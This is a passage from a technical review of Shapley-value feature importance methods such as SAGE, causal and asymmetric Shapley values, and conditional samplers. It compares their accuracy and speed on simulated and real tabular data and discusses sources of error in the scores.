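In the third dataset, some features affected the outcome both directly and through others. The neural network's CAGE scores gave little credit to the root cause, $x_1$, although it strongly affected the outcome through two other features. Breuer and colleagues suspect that flexible models learn correlations and make little use of the causal structure.

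They also predicted Alzheimer's disease from seven features in about 1,500 patient records. A neural network was 85% accurate and a random forest 88%. The causal order, based on medical studies, put age, sex, education and a genetic risk factor first, then the protein amyloid beta, then two other biomarkers. CAGE's scores differed little from SAGE's, although the last two biomarkers lost more credit than the other features. Nobody knows the true scores for these data, so the experiment can't show which method is more accurate. Breuer and colleagues compare CAGE only with a version of SAGE that they describe as assuming independence. A comparison with conditional SAGE would have shown how much of the change came from the causal order and how much from modelling dependence at all.

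### Genes and tumour stage

Clinical researchers often judge the value of genetic data by how much it improves a model that already uses clinical variables. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) argue in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* that this undervalues genes if they affect the outcome partly through the stage of the disease. They trained a random forest on data from 845 patients with colorectal cancer, of whom 253 had a relapse or other event, to predict relapse-free survival from gene activity, tumour stage, age, gender and tumour site. They measured its performance by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly, which is 0.5 for guessing. Retraining without the genes lowered the C-index only from 0.754 to 0.731.

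They then divided the full gain of 0.254 with conditional sampling, first over all orders and then over those with genes before stage:

| Feature | All orders | Genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumour site | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Even when all orders are allowed, the genes' score is more than five times the loss from leaving them out, because the Shapley value also counts what they contribute when stage is unknown. Both columns use the same model, patients and value function, so the further rise to 0.173 comes from assuming that genes come first and is not evidence that genes drive tumour stage. If an advancing tumour also changes gene activity, that assumption is at least partly wrong. Most of the rise went to two summaries of the gene data, a molecular subtype and a prediction of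 tumour stage from the genes, and the prediction gains credit because stage has to come later.

van de Wiel and colleagues chose asymmetric over causal Shapley values because they didn't know whether genes and variables such as age were correlated through a common cause or mutual influence. They also show that for a linear model with one gene and one measure of disease, the gene's asymmetric score equals its total effect in a standard mediation analysis, which separates direct from indirect effects. They nevertheless warn against giving asymmetric scores a causal interpretation without further assumptions.

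### Unknown graphs and wrong arrows

Data alone often can't determine the causal graph. If education and income are jointly normal, no amount of data on the two can show which row of the earlier table applies. Yet reversing the causal arrow between them changes education's asymmetric score from 2.56 to 0. Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal information would cancel the method's benefits, and they advise having an expert check it.

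Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, compute asymmetric values from a Bayesian network, a graph that describes how features depend on each other. Excluding some feature orders can make the calculation much faster, and for some networks it makes an intractable problem tractable. But they caution that the network's arrows are not necessarily causal. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the graph from data and weights each feature's contributions by its estimated effect on the target. A feature with no path to the target gets zero, so the method can hide a feature that the model uses even when the graph is correct.

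Asymmetric scores can also change abruptly when an analyst adds a causal arrow with zero strength. Heskes and colleagues use a model that returns 1 when two independent coin flips differ and 0 when they match. When the output is 1, each flip scores 0.25. Adding a zero-strength arrow from the first flip to the second changes their scores to 0 and 0.5, respectively. Causal scores don't change, because setting the first flip still has no effect on the second.

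Another difficulty arises when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a blood glucose test taken after breakfast. Both diabetes and the carbohydrates in the meal raise glucose. A good model lowers the predicted risk for someone who ate a lot, because breakfast explains part of the high reading. The causal scores of Heskes and colleagues are therefore negative for a large breakfast. Martin and Haufe call this false, which is right as a claim about diabetes, but the negative score describes the model correctly.

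Asymmetric scores give breakfast zero in this example, but they credit features inconsistently. A feature that affects the outcome only through a second feature gets credit, while a feature that the outcome affects only through a second feature gets none, however well it predicts the outcome alone. Martin and Haufe propose intervening on the other features while only observing the one being scored. This gives breakfast zero and avoids the inconsistency, but the scores no longer add up to a fixed total, and the method still needs the causal graph.

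One of the NeurIPS reviewers raised a more basic objection to causal Shapley values. Analysts withhold features to see how a model behaves without them, and the reviewer found it unclear why they should also imagine intervening on the features they keep. The answer depends on whether the user plans to change something in the world. A public health agency that could raise education levels has a reason to count education's indirect effects, while a lender checking which entries its software uses does not.

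## How can the dependence between features be estimated?

Conditional and asymmetric Shapley values both depend on the model's average prediction given the known features, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]$. One way to estimate it is to model how the features depend on each other, draw values for the missing ones and average the model's predictions. The other is to train a regression that predicts $f(X)$ from the known features alone.

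A sampler of missing features doesn't depend on the model $f$, so analysts can reuse it for every model with the same inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that one good sampler for a popular dataset could serve many researchers. A regression works for only one model, but once trained, it gives a coalition's value in a single step.

### Normal distributions and copulas

The simplest sampler treats the features as jointly normal. It needs only their means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, both estimated from the training data. Let $R$ be the set of missing features. Given $X_S = x_S$, they are normal with mean and covariance

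$$\mu_{R \mid S} = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{R \mid S} = \Sigma_{RR} - \Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SR},$$

where $\Sigma_{RS}$ holds the covariances between missing and known features, and the other blocks follow the same pattern.

Suppose heights have a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10, weights have a mean of 70 kg and a standard deviation of 15, and their correlation is 0.6. The covariance is then 90. For someone 193 cm tall, the mean weight is $70 + \tfrac{90}{100} \times 23 = 90.7$ kg and the variance is $225 - \tfrac{90^2}{100} = 144$, so the standard deviation is 12. To make one draw, the computer generates a standard normal number, say 0.5, and returns $90.7 + 0.5 \times 12 = 96.7$ kg. About 0.03% of conditional draws fall below 50 kg, compared with 9% of marginal draws.

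This sampler is fast and suits continuous features with roughly bell-shaped distributions. It assumes that the mean of each missing feature changes linearly with the known ones and that the spread around this mean is constant. It treats the sine and cosine of a random angle as independent because they are uncorrelated, although each determines the other up to sign. The sampler can also return impossible values, such as a negative income, and it fails when two known features are identical, because $\Sigma_{SS}$ then has no inverse.

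A Gaussian copula keeps each feature's own distribution and uses the normal distribution only for the dependence between features. The method in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* has three steps:

1. Convert each value to its percentile in the data, and the percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable.
2. Draw the missing features on this normal scale with the formulas above.
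3. Convert the draws back to percentiles, and look up the values at those percentiles in the data.

For example, an income at the 90th percentile becomes 1.28 on the normal scale. If the correlation with education on that scale is 0.8, education given this income has a mean of 1.03 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A standard normal draw of −0.5 then gives 1.03 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.73, which is the 77th percentile, so the sampler returns the education level at that percentile.

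The Gaussian copula handles skewed features and generates only values within the range of the data. But it assumes a normal pattern of dependence, so it fails when features are closely linked only at their extremes, such as share prices that crash together. A wrong copula biases the scores and can make their confidence intervals unreliable.

Vine copulas allow more varied patterns by building the dependence from pairs of features. With three features, whose percentiles are $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, the joint density of the percentiles is

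$$c(u_1, u_2, u_3) = c_{12}(u_1, u_2)\; c_{23}(u_2, u_3)\; c_{13 \mid 2}(u_{1 \mid 2}, u_{3 \mid 2}).$$

The last factor describes the dependence between features 1 and 3 that remains once feature 2 is known. Each factor can have its own shape, so vines suit continuous features whose dependence differs from pair to pair. In practice, software usually assumes that the last factor has the same shape for every value of feature 2, which makes the estimate inaccurate when the shape varies. The number of pairs also grows quickly, reaching 190 for 20 features, and errors in the first pairs carry over to later ones.

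*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) adds two other distributions with convenient conditional formulas. The generalized hyperbolic distribution allows skewness and heavy tails, and the Burr distribution is for positive values only. None of the parametric methods in the paper handles categorical features directly, so an analyst has to convert these features to numbers first.

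### Samplers that reuse real rows

Aas, Jullum and Løland also propose a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It gives each training row a weight according to how close its known features are to those of the case being explained:

$$w_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_k^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad v(S) \approx \frac{\sum_k w_k\, f\bigl(x_S, x^{(k)}_{\text{rest}}\bigr)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

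The distance $D_k$ accounts for the features' scales and correlations. When only one feature is known, it is the difference between the row's value and the case's value, measured in standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and the heights above, someone 1 cm taller than the case has a weight of 0.61, and someone 3 cm taller has 0.01. To save time, the method keeps only the rows with the largest weights, for example those that make up 90% of the total.

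With a small bandwidth $\sigma$, the estimate uses only very similar rows and is noisy. Increasing $\sigma$ reduces the noise but includes dissimilar rows, which moves the estimate towards marginal sampling. Choosing $\sigma$ by a statistical criterion for every coalition and case is slow, so Aas, Jullum and Løland also tried sharing one value among coalitions of the same size, and fixing it at 0.1.

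Kernel weighting suits continuous features with irregular distributions, such as two separate clusters. It fails when many features are known, because no row is then close on all of them. In their experiments it worked very well with few known features, but the normal and copula samplers did better with more. They therefore recommend using kernel weights for coalitions of up to three features and a parametric sampler for larger ones.

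*Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values* (Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas, 2020) proposes conditional inference trees for data with both numerical and categorical features. For each coalition, the method grows a tree that predicts the missing features from the known ones, splitting only where a significance test finds dependence. It then finds the leaf that contains the case being explained and draws the missing values from the training rows in that leaf. In the paper's simulations, this method often outperformed the alternatives.

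The method assumes that the known and missing features are independent within a leaf. If the tests detect no dependence, the tree has no splits and the method is the same as marginal sampling. This is correct when the features are independent, but in a small dataset the tests can miss real dependence because they have too little power. The method also needs a tree for every coalition except the empty and full ones, or 1,022 trees for 10 features.

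### Samplers that learn the joint distribution

An adversarial random forest learns the dependence between features once and can then condition on any coalition. The algorithm first creates artificial rows by drawing each feature separately, and trains a random forest to distinguish them from real rows. It then creates more realistic rows by drawing each feature separately within the forest's leaves, and repeats the process until the forest can no longer distinguish artificial rows from real ones. At that point the features are roughly independent within each leaf. To sample, the algorithm picks a leaf with probability proportional to how well it fits the known values, and draws the missing values from that leaf.

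In an example from Burk and colleagues, this sampler redraws the body mass of three penguins given their other features, including the island they live on. The real masses are 3,750, 4,200 and 4,650 grams, and the draws are 4,298, 3,850 and 3,989 grams. The draws need not match the real masses, because the other features don't determine a penguin's mass. The forest suits mixed data and assumes no particular distribution, but it takes more time and memory than the normal sampler. If its leaves are too large, the forest misses the dependence between features within each leaf, so its draws are too close to marginal ones.

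Neural networks can also learn all the conditional distributions at once. Frye and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses a row into a few hidden numbers $z$ and a decoder that turns $z$ back into a distribution over rows. They add a second encoder that has to guess $z$ from the known features alone. The estimated conditional distribution is

$$\hat p(x' \mid x_S) = \int p(x' \mid z)\, r(z \mid x_S)\, dz,$$

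where $p$ is the decoder and $r$ is the second encoder. To sample, the computer draws $z$ from $r$ and then a row from $p$. Training rewards the decoder for reproducing real rows and penalises the second encoder for disagreeing with the first.

This approach assumes that a few hidden variables can describe how the features vary together. It suits larger datasets with complicated dependence, and it can handle categorical features. Its main weakness is that training is random and sensitive to settings, such as the number of hidden variables and the size of the networks. Chen and colleagues add that it is difficult to tell whether one network is accurate for all the exponentially many conditional distributions.

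### Predicting the model's output directly

The second route is to estimate the conditional average $f_S$ by regression. The analyst keeps only the columns in $S$ and trains a regression with squared error to predict the model's output $f(X)$. This works because $f_S$ has the smallest squared error of any function of the features in $S$, as noted in the discussion of SAGE's definition. SPVIM instead predicts the real outcome $Y$, so it describes the data rather than the model.

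In SAGE's algorithm, the regression replaces the $m$ draws and their average. This removes the bias from using a finite number of draws but introduces the regression's own error.

The most direct version fits a separate regression for each coalition. It can handle categorical features if the chosen type of regression can, and it assumes that this type is flexible enough to represent $f_S$. Suppose $f = X_1X_2$, where both features are standard normal and their correlation is 0.8. Given $X_1$, the average output is $0.8X_1^2$. The best straight line through this parabola is flat, so linear regression gives $X_1$ no credit when it is the first feature added, although $X_1$ alone explains 1.28 of the output's variance of 1.64. More flexible regressions avoid this error but can take a long time to fit for every coalition.

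A surrogate model handles all coalitions with one regression. It needs inputs of a fixed length, so the analyst replaces missing values with a placeholder. Olsen and colleagues use zero and add a column for each feature to mark whether it is missing. A person 193 cm tall whose weight and age are missing becomes $(193, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1)$. Frye and colleagues instead use a value that never occurs in the data, such as −1, without extra columns.

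Listing every coalition for every row would give 254,000 training rows for 1,000 people and 8 features, and more than 65 million for 16 features. Drawing a random coalition for each row while training a neural network avoids this. A surrogate suits large datasets and analysts who need many explanations of one model. The approach assumes that one network can learn the averages for all coalitions, but the network may fit some of them poorly.

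Tabular foundation models make separate regressions much faster. The best known, TabPFN, is a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes a table of examples and a set of new rows, and predicts the outcomes of the new rows without further training. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) run it once for each coalition, with the coalition's features as the columns and $f(x)$ as the outcome. This suits small and medium-sized tables, and version 2.5 has a limit of 50,000 example rows. TabPFN assumes that the new problem resembles the synthetic ones, and it does worse when $f$ changes in steps, as a random forest's output does.

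Jullum and colleagues' R package, shapr, implements both routes, and their wrapper, shaprpy, makes them available in Python. The R package can run calculations in parallel and detect when the scores have converged.

### Accuracy and speed on simulated data

Researchers can measure the error in conditional scores directly only when they know the true distribution. In one experiment, Aas, Jullum and Løland used ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and a boosted-tree model. The table gives the average absolute error of the local Shapley values.

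| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 1.182 |
| Tree SHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Kernel weights | 0.307 |
| Kernel weights, with copula for larger coalitions | 0.236 |
| Kernel weights, with normal distribution for larger coalitions | 0.199 |

The best combination had about a sixth of the error of marginal sampling. The normal sampler beat the copula even though the features weren't normal, so a poor fit to the individual distributions doesn't always make the scores worse. Tree SHAP was no better than marginal sampling. In tests with three features, kernel weights did best when the data formed two well-separated clusters, while the normal sampler generally did best on normal data.

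Olsen and colleagues compared far more methods in 2023. They simulated eight normally distributed features, used 1,000 rows for training and explained 250 predictions from models of increasing complexity. When the features were correlated, the parametric samplers were usually the most accurate. Separate linear regressions did best for a linear model but poorly for models with interactions. The best regressions for those models were separate projection pursuit regressions, which add up smooth functions of weighted sums of the features. Neural-network surrogates were generally less accurate.

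These tests favoured the parametric samplers because the data were actually normal. When Olsen and Christensen repeated one of the experiments with Burr-distributed features, the parametric methods became notably less accurate. With only 100 training rows, marginal sampling became more competitive because there was too little data to estimate the dependence well.

Computing times in the 2023 study varied even more than accuracy. The next table is for a model with curved effects and interactions.

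| Method | Training | Explaining 250 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Under 1 second | 37 minutes |
| Conditional inference trees | 3 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Variational autoencoder | 56 seconds | 38 minutes |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1 minute 39 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Separate random forests | 59 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Surrogate network | 7 hours 32 minutes | 2 seconds |

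The samplers were slow mainly because the model being explained had to make so many predictions. With 250 draws for each of 254 coalitions and 250 cases, the normal sampler needed 15,875,000 predictions. A linear model can make that many in about 3 seconds, so sampling is a reasonable choice when the model is fast. Regression is worth using when the model is slow or there are many cases to explain, as there usually are for a global score.

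### Errors on real data

Nobody knows the true conditional averages for most real datasets, but Frye and colleagues found a way to compare methods without them. They measure how far the estimated value $\hat v_S$ is from the model's full prediction, averaged over cases and coalitions. For each coalition,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - \hat v_S(X_S))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid X_S)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_S(X_S) - \hat v_S(X_S))^2\bigr].$$

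The first term on the right is the same for every method, so the method with the lowest total has the smallest estimation error. The total can't reach zero because the known features don't fully determine the prediction.

If the outcome is the model's own output, the estimated value of a coalition is too low by exactly the second term. With two features, an error of $e$ in the value of feature 1 alone moves $e/2$ of global credit from feature 1 to feature 2. In the lending example, marginal sampling ignores what education reveals about income. The resulting error of 2.56 moves 1.28, education's entire conditional score, from education to income. A conditional sampler that captures only part of the dependence still moves part of that credit.

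Frye and colleagues tested their autoencoder and surrogate network on four datasets:

| Dataset | Marginal | Autoencoder | Surrogate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

For the drug survey, exact matching of rows was possible and gave a best possible value of 0.0436. Measured against that value, the surrogate removed about 97% of marginal sampling's avoidable error, and the autoencoder removed about half. The surrogate's results also varied less between training runs, and it needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision.

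Chen and colleagues concluded from such results that surrogates were more promising than separate regressions, which they considered computationally demanding and unrelated to the original model. Their second objection applies to regressions that predict the real outcome, but not to those that predict $f(X)$. TabPFN has since reduced the computation needed for separate regressions.

In a February 2026 study, Olsen and Christensen used the same measure on five datasets to compare TabPFN with the earlier study's results on the same data and models. Two of the datasets contain the same abalone, with and without the categorical feature. The TabPFN row gives its best result with separate regressions.

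| Method | Abalone (7 features) | Abalone (8) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Adult income (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 8.679 | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.182 | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Projection pursuit | 1.169 | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Random forests | 1.239 | 1.259 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| TabPFN | 1.135 | 1.142 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

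Marginal sampling was far worse than the other methods on the abalone data, where the average correlation between the continuous features is 0.89. TabPFN had the lowest error on the first three datasets, though its lead was small. On the abalone data with eight features, its error was about 3% lower than the autoencoder's, and it took 4 minutes while the autoencoder took almost 12 hours. On the diabetes data, where the model being explained was linear, separate linear regressions came within 0.001 of TabPFN's error in two seconds.

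The models for the wine and income data were tree ensembles, whose outputs change in steps. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only slightly worse than tree-based regressions in these cases. That is fair for the income data but understates the gap for the wine data, where random forests reduced the error by 0.074 compared with marginal sampling and TabPFN reduced it by only 0.016. The reported running time for the income data was three days with TabPFN instead of 35, but the running times are hard to compare because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the older methods ran on an ordinary one.

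By default, TabPFN averages eight passes with slightly altered inputs. A single pass gave nearly the same error on the income data and took about 11 hours. Using TabPFN as a surrogate worked less well. Olsen and Christensen first gave it the full table as examples and marked whole columns as missing only in the new rows. With version 2.5, its error on the diabetes data was then about 0.45, more than twice that of marginal sampling. They suspect that the synthetic training data contained few tables with whole columns missing. Adding examples with the same columns missing helped a lot.

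### Packages that disagree

Two programs can also give different scores for the same method. Burk and colleagues checked this in 2026 by comparing their package, xplainfi, with fippy and sage. They first simulated 5,000 rows in which the outcome was $2X_1 + X_3$ plus noise, and $X_2$ was correlated with $X_1$ but had no effect of its own. With a Gaussian sampler, xplainfi and fippy gave closely matching conditional SAGE scores. All three packages gave similar marginal scores, though those from sage varied slightly more.

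The second test used the bike rental data, with 12 features. The researchers converted the categories to integers because the normal sampler only accepts numbers. The conditional scores from xplainfi and fippy differed for two features, the year and whether it was a working day. Burk and colleagues attribute this to small differences in how the packages implement the sampler, combined with its use on categorical features.

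The year has only two values in these data. If these are coded 0 and 1, equally common and almost unrelated to the other features, about a third of the normal draws fall below 0 or above 1, and nearly all the others are fractions between them. The model's output for such values depends on how it extrapolates and interpolates, and on whether the package rounds or limits the draws. Conditional trees and adversarial forests avoid this problem because they can return real categories.

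The sampler doesn't explain every disagreement. On the bike data, the marginal SAGE scores from sage also differed from those of the other two packages, even though marginal sampling uses no normal distribution. Agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right either, because two packages with the same unsuitable sampler can make the same error.

### Skipping contributions that should be zero

Conditional SAGE is slow because every contribution needs conditional draws or a regression. *Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning* (Luther, König and Grosse-Wentrup, 2023) speeds this up by skipping contributions that should be zero. If the model is the best possible and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, a feature adds nothing to a coalition that already contains all the feature's information about the outcome. For example, if education affects the risk of default only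 through income, education adds nothing once income is in the coalition.

The d-SAGE method first learns a graph of the dependence among the features and the outcome. A search algorithm changes one arrow at a time to improve the graph's fit to the data, with a penalty for complexity. SAGE's usual algorithm then runs, but checks the graph before computing each contribution. If the known features block every path between the new feature and the outcome, it records a contribution of zero and skips the computation. The arrows don't have to show the true direction of causation, because d-SAGE uses the graph only to identify independence.

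Luther and colleagues tested this on twelve simulated datasets with 10 to 100 variables. Learning a graph took at most 40 seconds. The graph ruled out some of the contributions, and the running time fell by about the same share. For linear models on the sparsest graphs, the largest scores typically changed by less than 1%, and by 2.7% at most. The changes were somewhat larger for random forests, which weren't optimal models.

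They also used data on 1,885 people to predict nicotine use from twelve features. Five ordinary SAGE runs took more than 12 hours, while learning the graph took 0.035 seconds. About 38% of the contributions could be skipped, which would save a similar share of the time. Most scores hardly changed, but the score for education, one of the important features, fell by about a third.

If the graph misses an independence, the method only does some unnecessary computation, whereas if the graph shows a false independence, the method replaces a real contribution with zero. Luther and colleagues found almost no false independences in their simulations, but they advise users to compute some of the skipped contributions as a check.

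Even with a perfect graph, d-SAGE can give wrong scores if the model is poor. In the house-price example, the house number has no connection with the price, so d-SAGE would skip all its contributions and give it a score of 0. Its true SAGE score is −1, because the model uses it and predicts less accurately as a result. The scores would then add up to 9 instead of 8. d-SAGE is therefore unsuitable for finding features that harm a model.

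### Grouping correlated features

Grouping strongly correlated features also simplifies the problem. Aas, Jullum and Løland measure the association between two features by Kendall's $\tau$, which compares how the features rank pairs of cases. They use $1 - |\tau|$ as the distance between features and merge groups step by step, where the distance between two groups is the largest distance between a feature in one and a feature in the other. In their mortgage data, this reduced 28 features to 12 groups.

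Adding up the individual scores within each group makes the results easier to read, and it can reveal a group that matters although none of its members ranks highly. But it doesn't save any computation, because all the individual scores have to be computed first.

To reduce computation, the analyst has to treat each group as a single player from the start. The number of coalitions in the mortgage example then falls from more than 268 million to 4,096. Grouping also removes the hardest sampling problems, such as filling in a height in inches when the height in centimetres is known. If the groups are independent, marginal sampling is exact, because it copies all the missing values from one row, which preserves the dependence within each group.

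Features in a group do not get separate scores. The group's conditional score can also differ from the sum of the scores its members would have if scored separately, as the earlier example of three identical features showed. Analysts should therefore choose the groups for a reason, such as combining all the measurements from one instrument, and report the groups along with the scores.

### Checking a fitted sampler

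A simple way to check the sampler is to hide some features in real rows that weren't used to fit it, then have it fill them in. If the sampler is accurate, the completed rows have the same joint distribution as real ones. In the height and weight example, the correlation between the real heights and the sampled weights should be about 0.6. Checking only the distribution of the sampled weights isn't enough, because marginal sampling also reproduces that distribution but reduces the correlation to zero.

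Correlations can miss more complicated errors. A stricter check is to train a classifier to tell completed rows from real ones, using equal numbers of each. If its accuracy on new rows is clearly above 50%, the completed rows differ systematically from the real ones. The analyst should repeat the check for several coalitions, especially large ones, since a sampler can work well with one known feature and badly with ten.

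Some errors don't matter because the model doesn't use the features involved, so it also helps to compare the model's outputs on completed and real rows. In Frye and colleagues' outlier simulation, the outputs closely matched those for real data when rows were completed with conditional draws from the true distribution, but not when they were completed with marginal draws.

The squared-error measure is a more direct test of the coalition values. An analyst can compare the sampler's error on new rows with that of marginal sampling, and reject the sampler if its error isn't clearly lower. The default version of TabPFN 2.5 would fail this test on the wine data, because its error is 0.145, the same as that of marginal sampling.

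Testing on rows outside the sampler's training data matters for this measure too. If the case being explained is one of the training rows, kernel weighting with a very small bandwidth returns that same row. The completed row looks realistic and the squared error is close to zero, even though the sampler has learned nothing about the dependence. Every coalition then appears to determine the model's output.

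Finally, the analyst can test the whole calculation on simulated data with a known answer. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.8 and the model $2x_1$, the conditional scores should be close to 2.72 and 1.28. This test can reveal programming errors, but it can't show that the real features follow the assumed distribution. To check that assumption, the analyst can recompute the scores for the real data with a different kind of sampler. If the ranking of the features changes, it depends on the choice of sampler as well as on the model and the data.

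## When does a score show that a feature matters?

Even with a good sampler, an analyst has to decide whether a score differs from zero by more than chance, and what such a difference would mean. The answers depend on where the error in the score comes from and which version of the score the analyst computed.

### Three sources of error

An estimated score can be wrong because the program tried only some of the coalitions, because the dataset is small, or because the model is not the best possible one. In the lending example, education's conditional contribution is either 2.56 or 0, depending on the order, so an average over 100 random orders has a standard error of about 0.13, even if the program computes every contribution exactly. Using more orders reduces this error but not the error from a small dataset.

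The total to divide among the features is 4 in the population, but an estimate from 500 rows has a standard error of about 0.25. Sampling more feature orders can't reduce that error, because every order uses the same 500 rows.

The gap between the model and the best possible model matters only to someone who wants to learn about the outcome rather than the model. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* calls this gap model error and includes the effect of a small training set in it. A larger test set doesn't reduce this error, because it only makes measurements of the same imperfect model more precise.

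SAGE's original confidence intervals use the same standard error as its stopping rule, so they mainly cover the error from random sampling inside the algorithm. Differences between cases also add to the standard error, but a program can draw a million times from 500 rows, and the formula then counts the repeated draws as independent cases. The interval shrinks almost to a point around the score for those 500 rows. Burk and colleagues leave these intervals out of xplainfi's inference methods on the grounds that nobody knows their coverage (how often they contain the true value).

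The same problem affects stricter guarantees. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, to calculate an error margin for scores averaged over random orderings. The paper points out that this margin applies to the estimator's expected value and gives no information about the true Shapley effect. If the estimator is biased, its expected value differs from the true effect.

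For scores that describe a learning algorithm, xplainfi instead retrains the model on many random splits of the data and compares the results. The splits share most of their rows, so an ordinary t-test would understate the uncertainty. A correction by Nadeau and Bengio accounts for this overlap, and roughly doubles the standard error with 25 splits that each use 90% of the rows for training. Users can apply the correction to any score in the package, but the research Burk and colleagues cite in its favour concerns permutation importance, not SAGE.

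### The gap between the fitted model and the best one

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, show that the model's shortcomings can be the largest source of error. They study SAGE and leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), the rise in loss when an analyst retrains the model without one feature. Their central quantity is the excess risk, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds the lowest that any model could achieve.

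Let $\mathcal{E}_S$ be the excess risk when only the features in $S$ are known. The error in a SAGE score is then

$$\hat\phi_i - \phi_i^* = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w(S)\,\bigl[\mathcal{E}_S - \mathcal{E}_{S \cup \{i\}}\bigr] + \text{noise},$$

where $w(S)$ are the Shapley weights, $\phi_i^*$ is the score of the best model, and the noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ rows. (The published equation has the two excess risks the other way round, which reverses the sign.)

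In the house-price example, the fitted model $3A + H$ has SAGE scores of 9, −1 and 0 for floor area, house number and garden, and the best model, $3A + 2G$, has scores of 9, 0 and 4. The errors in the fitted model's scores are 0, −1 and −4. They sum to −5, and the model's excess risk is 5. By efficiency, the errors always sum to minus the full model's excess risk, as long as the mean prediction is right.

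Statistical theory often treats this error as negligible. Near the best model, the loss rises with the square of the distance from it, so if the distance shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the excess risk shrinks faster than the noise. Paillard and colleagues doubt that flexible models meet this condition, citing work showing that large neural networks typically converge more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ with $d$ features. Halving the distance takes 16 times as many rows at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, but about four million times as many at $n^{-1/22}$, the limit for 20 features.

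Their remedy is to train several models, average their predictions, and explain the ensemble. Researchers more often explain each model separately and average the scores, which reduces the noise but not the excess risk. Averaging the predictions reduces the excess risk when the loss is convex, as squared error and cross-entropy are. For LOCO with squared error, Paillard and colleagues show that using an ensemble of $B$ models whose outputs have a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the error by $\rho + (1-\rho)/B$. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the error falls by 45%. The result is exact only if the full and reduced models are equally biased, because ensembling reduces variance but not bias.

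In simulations with 20 features, explaining the ensemble gave more accurate SAGE and LOCO scores than averaging the scores of its individual models, for both random forests and neural networks. The researchers also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large health study. An ensemble of ten boosted-tree models explained 62% of the variance, while its members explained 54% on average. Two proteins that regulate insulin-like growth factors had clearly positive LOCO scores in the ensemble, but the error bars of their averaged scores largely overlapped zero.

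This remedy doesn't help an auditor, who has to explain the lender's model rather than a better one. The most accurate model also doesn't necessarily give the most accurate scores. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026) compares two pretrained models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and a penalised linear regression. It uses data simulated from known distributions, in 48 scenarios with 50 datasets each, so that the true importance of every feature can be calculated.

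The pretrained models predicted better than the boosted trees for every type of response. When the response consisted only of products of features, the pretrained models' excess risk was 0.22 and 0.27 of the outcome's variance, compared with 0.40 to 0.55 for the trees. The pretrained models also gave more accurate LOCO scores on average, but they had little advantage for conditional SAGE. In the nonlinear scenarios, the rank correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.80 and 0.81 for the pretrained models and between 0.79 and 0.82 for the trees.

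A likely reason is that the study had enough computing power for only 128 test rows in each SAGE calculation, and only in the scenarios with ten features, so sampling error may have hidden the differences between the models. The linear regression's scores were still much worse for nonlinear responses because it modeled them so inaccurately. Model error therefore isn't always the largest error, and an analyst who uses a better model may also need more computation to estimate its scores.

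### What a score of zero means

Even without estimation error, a zero means different things for different scores. A marginal score can be zero because two effects cancel, as in the earlier model $2x_1 - 1.6x_2$, where the two features have a correlation of 0.8.

When the outcome is the model's own output, none of the contributions to a conditional score is negative, so they can't cancel in this way. With real outcomes and an imperfect model, some contributions can be negative and cancel others, so a score of zero is again ambiguous.

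| Score | Guaranteed to be zero if | Can also be zero if |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SAGE | The model ignores the feature | The model uses it, but its contributions cancel |
| Shapley effects | The feature adds nothing to any coalition | Never |
| Conditional SAGE with real outcomes | The feature adds nothing to any coalition | Gains in some coalitions offset losses in others |
| SPVIM | The feature adds no predictive power to any coalition | Never |

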